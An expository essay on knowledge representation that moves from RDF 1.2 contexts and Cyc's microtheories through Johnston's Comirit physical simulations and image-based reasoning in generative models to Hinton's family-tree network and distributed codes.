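The graph describes the inner triple but doesn't assert it. In W3C's example, a graph records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is true.

Named graphs are an alternative to reification. A publisher can put all the facts from one source or one year into a graph and give it an IRI. SPARQL has supported named graphs since 2008, so Johnston's remark was already too strong for people who used them. However, the standard doesn't specify what a graph's name implies about its contents. A graph named `:year1960` might contain facts that were true in 1960 or facts that someone entered in 1960.

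RDF 1.2 became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage before a finished standard, in April 2026. The working group issued a draft guide to the changes in July (CADE Project, *W3C publishes draft guide to changes in RDF 1.2*, 2026), and its work runs until April 2027 (W3C, *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter*, 2025). Some software already supports triple terms, including the RDF4J toolkit (RDF4J, *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2*). But the standard also defines a basic level without them, and Tomaszuk and Champin note in *Round-Trippable RDF 1.2 Interoperability* that programs at this level can't read graphs with triple terms until the graphs are converted.

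The same information now takes two triples instead of five, so the complaint about complexity is out of date. Although the truth of a statement can now depend on context, RDF's symbols still have fixed meanings. W3C specifies that a term inside a triple term denotes the same thing as it does elsewhere. If someone records that mice can speak according to a certain cartoon, `:Mouse` still means what it means in a zoology database.

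RDF 1.2 also doesn't define what a program can infer from a context. W3C deliberately kept the meaning of `rdf:reifies` generic, so programmers have to agree that "until 1973" means the statement was true in 1960 and false in 1980.

### Truth within a context

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a logic that includes rules for reasoning with contexts. He wrote ist(*c*, *p*), where "ist" is short for "is true", to say that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*.

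Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, applies this idea on a large scale through contexts called microtheories. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that about 10,000 of them have names. They cover periods, places, cultures and the beliefs of particular people. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and still answer in its real-world context that there are none. Each microtheory has background assumptions that apply to everything in it, so statements about 2023 don't each have to begin with "in the year 2023".

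A simplified example can show how contexts settle whether a mouse can speak. Let Field and Cartoon be two contexts that are special cases of a third, Everyday:

- ist(Everyday, every mouse eats)
- ist(Field, no mouse speaks)
- ist(Cartoon, every mouse speaks)
- ist(Cartoon, Mickey is a mouse)

The system also needs a rule that carries statements from one context to another, which McCarthy called lifting. A simple lifting rule is that whatever is true in a context is also true in its special cases:

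ist(*d*, *p*) ∧ specialises(*c*, *d*) ⇒ ist(*c*, *p*)

The rule carries "every mouse eats" from Everyday to Cartoon, where it implies that Mickey eats. Cartoon's own statements imply that he speaks. This causes no contradiction, because Cartoon is not a special case of Field, so "no mouse speaks" stays in Field. Other lifting rules change the statements they move. For example, "Mickey speaks" in Cartoon should become "the cartoon shows Mickey speaking" in Everyday.

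Editors have to choose carefully where to put each statement. If an editor had put "no mouse speaks" in Everyday, the rule would have carried it into Cartoon and caused a contradiction. Cyc treats almost all its knowledge as true by default, so exceptions can override it. A tool also warns editors when a new statement seems to contradict an old one. Lenat and Marcus usually welcome these conflicts, which prompt editors to work out the context in which each statement holds.

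There is no general method for lifting assertions from one context to another. If *P* is true in one context and "*P* implies *Q*" is true in another, Cyc has to determine in which contexts it is reasonable to expect *Q*. Lenat and Marcus call this one of the most important things to know about contexts. Cyc's editors write rules for it, just as they write rules about devices or emotions.

### Replacing contexts with more symbols

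A programmer could avoid the two contexts by splitting *Mouse* into *Natural_Mouse* and *Cartoon_Mouse*, as Johnston and Williams did. Even if such a translation is always possible, it creates extra work. Lenat and Marcus consider how Cyc might explain that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. Cyc has a rule that any two biological groups are separate unless one is part of the other, so no moose is a mouse. If *Cartoon_Mouse* had no connection to the biological classification, this rule wouldn't apply to Mickey. Someone would have to restate it for cartoon animals, along with everything else that cartoon mice share with real ones.

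Lenat's overview *CYC* (1995) reports roughly 100,000 general concepts. Giving each one a separate symbol in each of 10,000 contexts would also require a billion symbols, most of them redundant, because few concepts change their meaning from one context to the next. Contexts can also be combined, and 10,000 of them form almost 50 million pairs. Cyc therefore has functions that produce combined contexts on demand, so editors don't have to name every combination. Beliefs can nest without limit too, since Bob may have an opinion about what Alice thinks happens in the cartoon, and Alice may have an opinion about Bob's opinion.

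A finite program could build long names such as *Mouse_Cartoon_Alice_Bob* and use rules that split them into parts. But those rules would process *Mouse* together with its neighbours, so the context would still be there. If the rules treated each name as a single unit, someone would have to write separate rules for every name, and no finite program could contain them all. It is therefore doubtful that renaming can always remove context, although this argument doesn't prove that it can't.

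Giving each predicate an extra slot for the context, as in *Speaks*(*Mickey*, *Cartoon*), works better than renaming. *Speaks* then has one fixed meaning, a relation between a creature and a context. The method also handles nested beliefs, because *Belief*(*Bob*, *Belief*(*Alice*, *Cartoon*)) uses only symbols with fixed meanings. Lenat and Marcus place Cyc in the tradition of philosophers and AI researchers who recommended such a slot. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, lists context-independent meanings among the characteristics of logic-based systems, though he treats these characteristics as matters of degree. He adds that people can often, though perhaps not always, translate a logic of time or knowledge into ordinary logic by treating moments or possible worlds as objects. On this reading, Cyc's symbols are about as context-free as RDF's, and the line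 between the two symbolic classes depends on how one describes a system.

The extra slot still doesn't state everything a context contains. Lenat and Marcus point out that one could describe a car accident forever, down to the position of each blade of grass, and that nobody will ever state most of these details. Similarly, the name *Cartoon* doesn't settle whether a mouse that stays silent throughout the film can speak. McCarthy observed that a critic can usually think of a wider context in which an axiom, as written, fails. So a programmer who adds a slot for every context she has noticed can't be sure she has noticed them all.

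### Expressive languages and slow inference

Reasoning about contexts, beliefs and general rules takes a richer language than plain triples, and richer languages tend to make inference slower. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman drew attention to this tradeoff in the 1980s. Davis describes how it affects several common logics:

| Language | What it can state | How inference behaves |
|---|---|---|
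| Propositional logic | Particular facts joined by "and", "or" and "not", but no general rules | Intractable in the worst case, though programs often handle thousands or millions of facts |
| Datalog | General rules without functions such as "the mother of" | Always possible to finish with an answer |
| Horn logic | Rules of the form "if all these hold, then that holds", with functions | May run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow, but often efficient |
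| First-order logic | Any combination of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not" | May run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow |

Much of the difference comes from functions. With 100 named people and no functions, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible facts of the form "*x* is an ancestor of *y*", so a program can check them all and stop. Once the language contains "the mother of *x*", it also contains "the mother of the mother of *x*", and so on without end. A program that hasn't found a proof may then have no way to determine whether to keep searching. No algorithm can always avoid this problem for all of first-order logic.

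Lenat and Marcus argue that common sense needs the richer languages anyway. For example, every Swede has a king and every Swede has a mother, but only the king is the same for all of them. With *y* ranging over Swedes, logic expresses the difference through the order of "some" (∃) and "all" (∀):

∃*x* ∀*y* *King*(*x*, *y*)

∀*y* ∃*x* *Mother*(*x*, *y*)

Cyc's developers consider even first-order logic too weak to express much of what people say, such as that one government hopes another believes something about a third. Cyc's language, CycL, therefore goes beyond first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements.

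To make reasoning in this language fast enough, Cyc stores the same knowledge in several forms and has a specialised reasoner for each type of problem. It had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States", and so on up to the Milky Way. It stores in advance every pair of places where one is in the other. A chain of 30 places has 29 links but 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 such pairs. Storing them all takes more memory but replaces a long search with one lookup. Another reasoner balances chemical equations. At each step, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, until it solves the problem or runs out of time.

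Cyc originally kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Lenat and Marcus present all this as a way to overcome the tradeoff, though Cyc seems to have given up completeness instead. People can write almost anything in CycL, but Cyc draws only the conclusions its reasoners can reach in time. This is probably a sensible choice, since people don't draw every conclusion from what they know either.

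Taken literally, Johnston and Williams's condition requires a system to believe a sentence exactly when the meanings in its run entail it. Cyc fails this condition because it misses some of the entailed sentences. Any program that always stops will miss some consequences of a sufficiently rich first-order theory, so other systems would fail it too. A more useful condition would require a system's conclusions to follow from its interpreted states without requiring it to reach every conclusion that follows.

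### What Cyc cost and achieved

By 1995, about a hundred person-years of work on Cyc had produced around a million hand-written axioms. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus reported tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc's editors found much of this knowledge by looking for what writers leave unsaid. If a text says that a horse entered a barn while "its head" was still wet, readers know that the head is the horse's. An editor would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for a more general statement, such as "animals have heads".

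Lenat and Marcus describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic as one of Cyc's successes. Patient databases contained many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them unreliable. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain a given correlation, for example from a mutation through a nearby gene and a protein to early bone loss. This chain also predicted that the patient would have slightly elevated active vitamin D, which researchers could check against the database. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) mentions that Cyc spotted possible insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because they had once sat next to each other. Explicit symbols are valuable in both cases because a person can inspect every step of the reasoning.

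These accounts rely on people who worked on Cyc, and outsiders have been less impressed. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and judges that the project failed. Lenat had predicted that enough hand-written knowledge would let Cyc learn by reading, but Liu finds no sign that this led to general intelligence. He adds that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offer. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, Lenat's company, possibly because the system is closed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is more sympathetic and calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

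Without public tests, it is hard to tell how much the microtheories helped. Cyc's disappointing record is better evidence against writing down common-sense knowledge by hand than against letting meaning depend on context, because writing its tens of millions of statements would have been at least as much work in a context-free system.

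## Reasoning with simulations and images, from Comirit to current models

Johnston's system, Comirit, keeps most of its common-sense knowledge in simulations. To explain why, he compared Cyc with a computer game like *Half-Life*. Cyc answers a query about doors with facts, for example that a door is a kind of "portal covering" and that doors go with doorways. In the game, a door also swings on its hinges, keeps people out and hides more or less of the next room depending on how far open it is, although nobody wrote these facts down as statements. Johnston counted simulations as iconic because a small change in a simulation usually corresponds to a small change in the thing it models.

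### How Comirit simulates a mug of coffee

A Comirit simulation consists of a clock, a graph, annotations and constraints. The graph holds the structure that hardly changes. For a mug of coffee, it contains small point masses for the ceramic and the liquid, springs that join the ceramic masses, corners that keep neighbouring springs at a fixed angle, and hulls, which are triangular patches of surface stretched between three masses. Annotations are the numbers attached to these parts, such as the position of a mass or the stiffness of a spring. Constraints are the rules that update the numbers at every tick of the clock. The mug needs seven of them:

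- Momentum moves each mass about as far as it moved in the previous tick, with a little damping.
- Gravity moves each mass downwards.
- Springs pull or push in proportion to how far they are from their normal length, and they break if they stretch too far.
- Corners resist bending in the same way.
- Liquid masses repel each other when they come too close.
- Liquid masses attract each other weakly when they are slightly further apart, which produces surface tension.
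- Hulls turn back any mass that is about to pass through them.

The momentum rule, for example, is *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + (1 − *d*)(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is a coordinate and *d* is the damping. If a mass has just moved from 10.0 to 10.4 mm and the damping is 5%, it moves another 0.38 mm, to 10.78 mm. The other constraints then adjust this position in a fixed order. The hulls come last, so no other rule can push coffee through the side of the mug.

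The simulation can produce a spill even though none of its seven rules describes spilling. If something pushes the rim sideways, the masses there move, the springs drag the rest of the mug along, and the mug tips over. Gravity then carries the liquid past the rim, and the repulsion between liquid masses spreads it across the table.

The meaning of a single mass is less clear. Johnston points out that 100 masses of 5 g or 500 masses of 1 g may model the same 500 g toy equally well, so a mass doesn't have to match any particular part of the toy. This supports his view that the simulation represents objects as wholes. But, as with the pixels of a photograph, someone could reply that each mass means "the matter around this point", which would put Comirit's simulations in the symbolic class.

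### Proof by cases, with simulations inside

A simulation can predict what an action will do but can't choose between actions, so Comirit uses an analytic tableau to choose. This is a standard method in logic for working through cases. The program starts from the statements it must satisfy, splits into branches wherever a statement contains "or", and closes any branch that contains a contradiction. Johnston's main idea was to let branches contain simulations as well as formulas.

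In his example, a household robot has to carry a 500 g mug of coffee to the sink without spilling. It can apply a force of 0.1 newtons or 0.01 newtons for one second. The query is:

(high-force ∨ low-force) ∧ ¬mess

1. The rule for "and" (∧) separates the choice of force from the requirement that there be no mess.
2. The rule for "or" (∨) creates one branch for each force.
3. Definitions replace *high-force*, *low-force* and *coffee* with numbers.
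4. Another rule runs a simulation in each branch and adds the result, either *mess* or ¬*mess*.
5. The high-force branch now contains both *mess* and ¬*mess*, so it closes. The low-force branch stays open, and it describes a safe action.

To keep the example short, Johnston replaced the full simulation with a formula that divides force by mass to get a speed and reports a mess if the speed exceeds 0.01 metres per second. However, he mistakenly multiplied force by mass to get the speeds he gives, 0.05 and 0.005. Dividing gives 0.2 and 0.02, so both actions would spill the coffee. A limit of 0.1 would restore the intended result, and the error does not affect the method.

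The full simulation produces only positions and other numbers, so someone must write a rule for when those numbers count as a mess. Johnston wrote such rules as he needed them. He expected a rich system to need only a few basic terms for shape, texture, appearance and position, and suggested defining a mess partly as liquid outside a container. That condition also fits a lawn after rain, which isn't a mess, so translating between simulations and words may take more work than he hoped.

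Logic also helps with the problem that simulations only run forwards. If the robot finds a mug lying in a puddle of coffee, it can't run the simulation backwards to find out what happened. Because of friction and damping, a knock and a fall may end in nearly the same puddle, and small rounding errors would ruin a reverse calculation. The tableau can instead create a branch for each candidate cause, simulate each one forwards and close the branches that don't end in the observed puddle. This works only if the true cause is among the candidates.

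Some knowledge, such as the order of courses in a meal, has nothing to do with physics. In Johnston's simplified version of a benchmark about eating an airline meal, a robot faces a sandwich, a cookie and a cup of coffee. Logical rules about the order of courses exclude the cookie and the coffee. The simulation excludes lifting the sandwich by its top slice, because the sandwich would fall apart. The robot can still lift it from below, quickly or slowly.

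### Seven laws and an egg

Johnston's main test of simulation was the egg-cracking problem, which Ernest Davis had posed as a benchmark for common-sense reasoning. In the problem, a cook cracks an egg on the edge of a bowl, separates the halves of the shell and lets the contents fall in. A good representation should also cover variations, such as a paper bowl, an upside-down bowl, or a coconut instead of the egg.

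In Comirit, the egg is a shell of masses and springs filled with liquid masses, and the seven constraints from the mug apply without change. When the egg hits the bowl, some springs in the shell stretch past their limit and break, opening a crack through which the liquid flows into the bowl. Small programs then inspect the scene and, for example, classify the shell as cracked because it contains broken springs. In a run with the bowl upside down, the liquid spilled onto the table. In another run, a hard-boiled egg didn't crack, which is doubtful, because people often crack hard-boiled eggs on hard edges.

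Johnston compared this with AI researcher Leora Morgenstern's logical theory of the same problem, which has 92 axioms and definitions. By his count, her theory at least partly covers 4 of 11 variations. He argued that Comirit could cover all 11, mostly by changing the numbers that describe the objects, though a paper bowl would need another rule because paper weakens when wet.

Comparing 7 laws with 92 axioms makes Comirit look simpler than it is, because the count leaves out the shapes and material properties that the simulation also needs. Johnston built the models by hand and adjusted their numbers until they behaved realistically. He made one early egg by deforming a model of a ball-shaped carbon molecule from a chemistry website. He also left out the cook and applied forces directly to the objects, as the published logical solutions had done. His demonstration gives good reason to think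 that simulations are easy to extend, but little evidence of how accurately they predict what real eggs do.

A program could learn some of the numbers by itself. Johnston tested this with toys in a two-dimensional virtual world. Comirit saw a toy before and after a single push, and estimated the toy's mass and elasticity well enough to predict the results of new pushes with about 95% of pixels correct. But the toys, like Comirit's simulations, consisted of masses and springs, so the program already had the right kind of physics. It would probably learn more slowly from real toys.

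### What a picture gives and what it demands

Recanati (2008), in *Hybrid Reasoning and the Future of Iconic Representations*, uses a simple example to show why pictures can make reasoning efficient. Ann sits to the left of Gaston on a bench, and Gaston sits to the left of Isabel. To prove from these sentences that Ann is to the left of Isabel, a program also needs the rule that "left of" is transitive, and it has to apply that rule. If it instead writes the initials in order, it gets:

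A G I

Ann is now to the left of Isabel in the picture, although nobody added that fact. The program must compare their positions to find this out, but it needs no chain of inferences. This advantage grows with the number of objects. Cyc stored 435 pairs for a chain of 30 places. A program could instead draw the places as nested circles and answer each question by comparing two of them.

Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon analysed this kind of advantage in 1987. One reason for it is what Recanati calls localization. A diagram can keep the information about an object in one place, whereas a list of sentences may spread it across many places that a program has to search for.

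The drawback is that a picture must specify details that a sentence can leave open. "The cup is beside the plate" doesn't specify a side, but a picture has to put the cup on the left or the right. If the program draws it on the left, it may later treat that position as a fact. To avoid this, it needs two pictures, one for each side. If a spoon and a glass are also beside the plate, each on an unknown side, it needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pictures, while a description in words needs only two more sentences.

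Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander called this property specificity. As Recanati explains, they classified representations by how much they can leave open. In the most restricted systems, each representation fits exactly one situation. Adding a symbol for "unknown" makes a system more flexible. For example, a faint cup on each side of the plate could mean that the cup is on one side or the other, and faint spoons could do the same for the spoon. The picture allows four arrangements. Limiting these to the two with the cup and spoon on opposite sides would require a note in words.

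Specificity can also be useful. Many kinds of diagram cannot show a contradiction. For example, a drawing of people on a bench cannot show Ann both to the left and to the right of Gaston. So if a set of facts can be drawn in such a diagram, the facts are consistent.

Johnston suggested that Comirit could handle vague statements by sampling. For "the mug is on a table", it would create several simulations with different tables and positions, then run each one briefly to discard implausible cases, such as a mug balancing on its edge. Sampling is a sensible way to make predictions, but it can't prove a general claim. If the coffee stays in the mug in 20 simulations, it might still spill in the 21st. A logical proof would cover every case, if someone could write down the right axioms.

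### Concepts as regions in a space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a more abstract iconic format, called conceptual spaces. Each axis is a quality such as size, weight or brightness. An object is a point, and similar objects lie close together. A concept is a convex region, which means that every point on the straight line between two members is also a member.

For example, a space for crockery could use width and height in centimetres. Suppose a typical cup is at (8, 9), a typical bowl at (16, 7) and a typical plate at (24, 2). A simple way to form concepts is to give each object the name of the nearest typical example, which always produces convex regions. A new vessel at (11, 8) is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 from the typical cup and √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 from the typical bowl, so it counts as a cup.

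Regions can leave open some details that a picture must specify. A point must have an exact width and height, but "it is a cup" allows any point in the cup region. Combinations with "or" are still awkward. "Cup or plate" is not a convex region, because the point halfway between the typical cup and the typical plate, (16, 5.5), is a bowl. Gärdenfors would not regard that as a defect, since people have little use for a concept that covers cups and plates but excludes bowls.

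The usefulness of a conceptual space depends on its axes and their weights. Width and height separate cups from plates but don't indicate whether a cup is clean, and weighting height much more than width would change how some vessels are classified. Johnston classed conceptual spaces as iconic because their distances reflect similarity, although a single coordinate such as "8 cm wide" also has its own meaning.

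### Models that draw their reasoning

Johnston had to build his scenes by hand, but generative models can now produce images and videos of almost anything. Some researchers therefore use generated pictures as steps in reasoning. *Visual Planning*, for instance, lets a model plan entirely in images. *Visual Planning* (2025) starts from the objection that once a program has turned a picture into names and relations, the rest is a language problem and no longer draws on the picture. Its alternative is a sequence of images in which each new image depends on the starting image *v*₀ and on all the images generated so far:

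*v*ᵢ ~ π(*v*ᵢ | *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the model, and ~ means that it samples the next image from a probability distribution. The plan contains no written actions. A marker that appears one square further right in the next image represents a step to the right.

Video generators work in a similar way. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues found in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Google DeepMind's Veo 3 could solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles without task-specific training. They call these abilities early forms of visual reasoning.

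Even when the images are the answer, the model might work out the whole route internally before it draws the first step. Researchers could test this by moving the marker partway through a sequence. If the later images continue from the new position, the model is using the earlier images to plan.

### Whether the picture does any work

In many tasks the answer is a word or a number, so a model could ignore its own drawing. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 13 pairs of models on such tasks. Each pair combined an image generator with a vision-language model, which takes images and questions as input and answers in text. The vision-language model first wrote a hint describing a helpful picture. The generator drew it, and the vision-language model then answered with both the original and the new picture available. For comparison, each vision-language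 model also answered without a generated picture.

The table gives the accuracy of two models, in per cent, with pictures from the generator Nano-Banana. It covers five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.0 Flash, direct | with picture | Qwen3-VL 8B, direct | with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small objects in large photographs (VSTAR) | 88.0 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Reading charts (ChartQAPro) | 66.4 | 58.1 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
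| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | 78.6 | 74.5 | 61.2 | 60.7 |
| Spatial questions for robots (ERQA) | 66.8 | 64.3 | 44.3 | 40.0 |
| Whether an object would fit in a place (RoboSpatial-Compatibility) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 61.6 | 72.4 |

Across all pairs and tasks, the generated pictures lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 cases, by 3.7 percentage points on average. Most of the models were small and open, so stronger ones may do better. But Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate model without pictures on eight of the ten tasks, and its accuracy fell the most on average.

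Specificity explains some of the failures. Any drawing of a stool must have some colour and size, and in one example the generator drew a large white stool where the original photograph had a small blue one. Other failures started before the drawing. In a sample of wrong answers, Yu and colleagues traced 66% to a bad hint, 28% to a faulty picture and 6% to the final answer.

To separate the effect of the picture from that of the hint, they gave Qwen3-VL 8B the same hint each time and changed only what followed it. On VSTAR, the model answered 60.2% of questions correctly with no extra picture, 58.6% with a second copy of the original and 49.7% with a generated picture. So the model did use the generated picture, but the picture mostly misled it. On 43 questions where the hint called for a closer view, the model answered 72.1% correctly with a crop of the original photograph and 51.2% with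 a generated picture.

Accurate pictures can help. On a maze task, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 44.7% without a picture, 40.0% with a generated one and 49.8% with a correct one supplied by the researchers. Gains were consistent only on the task of judging whether an object would fit in a place, where 12 of the 13 pairs improved. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because drawing the object in position shows exactly the situation in question. That is plausible, but the hint may account for much of the gain. In the control with a fixed hint, the picture added only 1.9 points on this task (95% confidence interval −5.7 to 8.6).

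These models had little or no training in using their own drawings. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which tests models that both understand and generate images, found that models without training in image editing often produced chaotic or irrelevant pictures when they had to draw before answering.

Even after training on examples, a model may not use the pictures it draws. In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BAGEL to answer questions about a room, such as how many chairs it contains, from two overlapping views. The model learned to draw a plausible intermediate picture and then answer correctly. Yet accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the picture at test time, because the model was answering directly from the original views.

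They then changed the training with a method they call View Dropout, which hides half of one view while the model produces its answer but leaves both views fully visible while it draws. The missing information can therefore reach the answer only through the drawing. After this training, the answers did depend on the drawing. On five sets of real-world questions, the best version was on average 6.7 points more accurate than the original BAGEL. This gain includes the benefit of extra training on spatial questions, so a fairer comparison is with versions trained on the same questions to answer directly or reason in text. Yang and colleagues also trained such versions and report that visual reasoning does improve performance.

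The kind of picture also mattered. A view from a high corner of the room shows the layout well, but the model couldn't learn to draw it reliably. A panorama was informative and learnable, and it gave the best results on new scenes. A model that depends on its drawings inherits their mistakes, so making it depend on them helps only if the drawings are good enough.

Comirit doesn't need such training, because the simulation is its tableau's only source of information about whether the coffee spills. However, its designers have to specify how the simulation and the logic connect. Generative models don't need that specification, but researchers have to test whether the picture contributes to the reasoning.

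Drawing every pixel of a picture may be wasteful if a model needs only some of the information in it. *Oddin* (2026) replaces the intermediate pictures with short blocks of learned vectors and draws only the final image. The vectors don't have to resemble anything, so they can leave out details that a picture would have to specify, but people can no longer check the intermediate steps by looking at them.

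## Concepts spread over many units in Hinton's family-tree network

The parts of a list of numbers can have meanings even if the list doesn't resemble what it represents. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on facts about two families. He found that several of its hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, stood for recognisable properties of people, although the network had not been given those properties.

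### Learning who is whose aunt

One family was English and the other Italian. Each had twelve members in three generations, and the two trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and everyone who had that relationship to the person. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The two trees together contained 104 facts, using twelve relationships such as father and niece.

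The network had five layers:

1. The input layer had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relationships. One unit in each group was on, for example "Colin" and "has-aunt".
2. The second layer had six units that received only the person and six that received only the relationship.
3. The third layer had 12 units that combined the two.
4. The fourth layer had six units.
5. The output layer had 24 units, one for each possible answer.

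Each unit after the first layer turned its weighted sum *x* into an activity between 0 and 1 with the function *y* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The input did not show that Colin and Charlotte were brother and sister, because the input patterns for any two people differed in the same way. The network had to learn such similarities from the facts.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, in 1,500 passes, and held back the other four. By the end it answered all 100 correctly, with activities above 0.8 for the right people and below 0.2 for everyone else. He trained it twice, from different random starting weights. If any activity above 0.5 counts as a yes, one network got all four held-back facts right and the other got three.

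There were only eight test answers, but simple association would probably have got them wrong, because the person in each question had never appeared with the right answer during training and had often appeared with other answers. The network must have learned something more general about families.

In Hinton's family-tree network, only one person unit is on at a time, so the activity of each second-layer unit depends on a single weight. A weight of 3 gives an activity of about 0.95, a weight of 0 gives 0.5, and a weight of −3 gives about 0.05. Hinton could therefore read from the weights how the network represented each person. The first of the six units mainly separated English people from Italians. The second encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation. The sixth encoded the branch of the family.

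Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family also helped with the other. But because of this sharing, the output in all four test cases also leaned slightly towards the right person's counterpart.

None of the six units representing people encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. They probably didn't encode it because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female. One of the six units representing relationships did nothing but predict the answer's sex. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex.

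The network answers questions by combining many small regularities, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, the aunt of someone in the youngest generation belongs to the middle generation and has the same nationality as that person. These two regularities leave three women who could be Colin's aunts, Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. Victoria is his mother, so the network needs at least one more regularity to exclude her.

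### Do hidden units have meanings?

Johnston and Williams used neural networks as their standard example of systems whose hidden units may have no individual meaning, but Hinton's network shows that hidden units can acquire clear meanings without anyone assigning them. Some of its weights also have meanings. For example, the weight from "Colin" to the generation unit encodes his generation.

Hinton clearly interpreted three of the six person units and one of the six relationship units, but he didn't interpret the twelve units in the middle layer. The whole network therefore doesn't belong in the symbolic class, where every unit needs a meaning. He made the weights easier to read by shrinking each of them by 0.2% after every update, so that only the useful ones stayed large. Without this shrinking, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes, but he ran the version with shrinking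 for all 1,500. The unusually tidy domain also helped. Large language models are harder to read unit by unit, partly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

### One unit per thing, or one pattern per thing

The family-tree network uses both local and distributed codes. In a local code, like the one in its input layer, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define it in *Distributed Representations*, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

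Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each unit stands for one thing. If each pattern across the units stands for one thing, they can represent up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, counting the pattern in which every unit is off. The first scheme, a local code, has an advantage when the network must represent several things at once. The family-tree network can give the answer "Margaret and Jennifer" by switching on two output units. If the two names were patterns such as 1100000000 and 0110000000, switching on both would give 1110000000, which might be the pattern for a third person.

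Distributed codes are attractive mainly because they generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A toy network with four units can show why. The first unit is on for every ape, and the other three stand for whatever distinguishes chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons, so each ape has two active units. The network's estimate that an ape likes onions is the sum of the weights from its active units, and all the weights start at zero. After each lesson, the network divides the correction equally between the weights from the two active units.

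| Estimate that it likes onions | At the start | After "chimpanzees do" | After "gibbons don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gorilla | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gibbon | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first lesson raises the estimate for gorillas because they share the ape unit with chimpanzees. The second lowers it, though not to zero, which seems sensible given that one ape likes onions and another doesn't. But the second lesson also damages what the network had learned about chimpanzees. This interference comes from the same shared unit as the generalisation to gorillas. If the network repeats both lessons many times, the estimates settle at 1 for chimpanzees, 1/3 for gorillas and 0 for gibbons.

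Interference and generalisation would both disappear if the patterns had no overlap, or more generally if they were orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. A local code is the extreme case, where learning about chimpanzees does not change the gorilla unit. To generalise, local networks need another process, such as letting activity spread from each unit to the units for similar things, which designers have to add.

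Sharing units also changes how damage affects a network. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. Removing an intermediate unit usually made the network slightly less reliable on several words rather than erasing one. In 10,000 tests with a missing unit, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word.

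### Distributed codes with readable and unreadable units

Not every distributed code needs Johnston and Williams's distributed class. In the ape network, every unit stands for a property, so the symbolic class is enough. The same is true of the output of NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. It represented each speech sound as a pattern over units for features such as "nasal", and each unit was used for many sounds.

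A pattern can be ambiguous even when each of its units has a clear meaning. *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2020) illustrates distributed coding by describing each word by its numbers of vowels and consonants. "Mouse" becomes (3, 2) and "cat" becomes (1, 2). Both numbers have exact meanings, but "eats" and "some" both become (2, 2), so a program cannot always recover the word from its numbers.

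The distributed class is necessary when the patterns have meanings but the units don't. One way to make such a code is to give each person in the family trees a random pattern, so that each unit is on for an arbitrary group of people. Hinton pointed out that one can always describe a unit by the group of people that switches it on, which avoids the question of whether the network understands a property such as "old". But there are 2²³, or more than eight million, ways to divide 24 people into two groups, and very few of them match a property that has a name. A unit that is on for Colin, Maria, Arthur and nine others technically has a meaning, but it is surely one of the contrived meanings that Johnston and Williams wanted to exclude.

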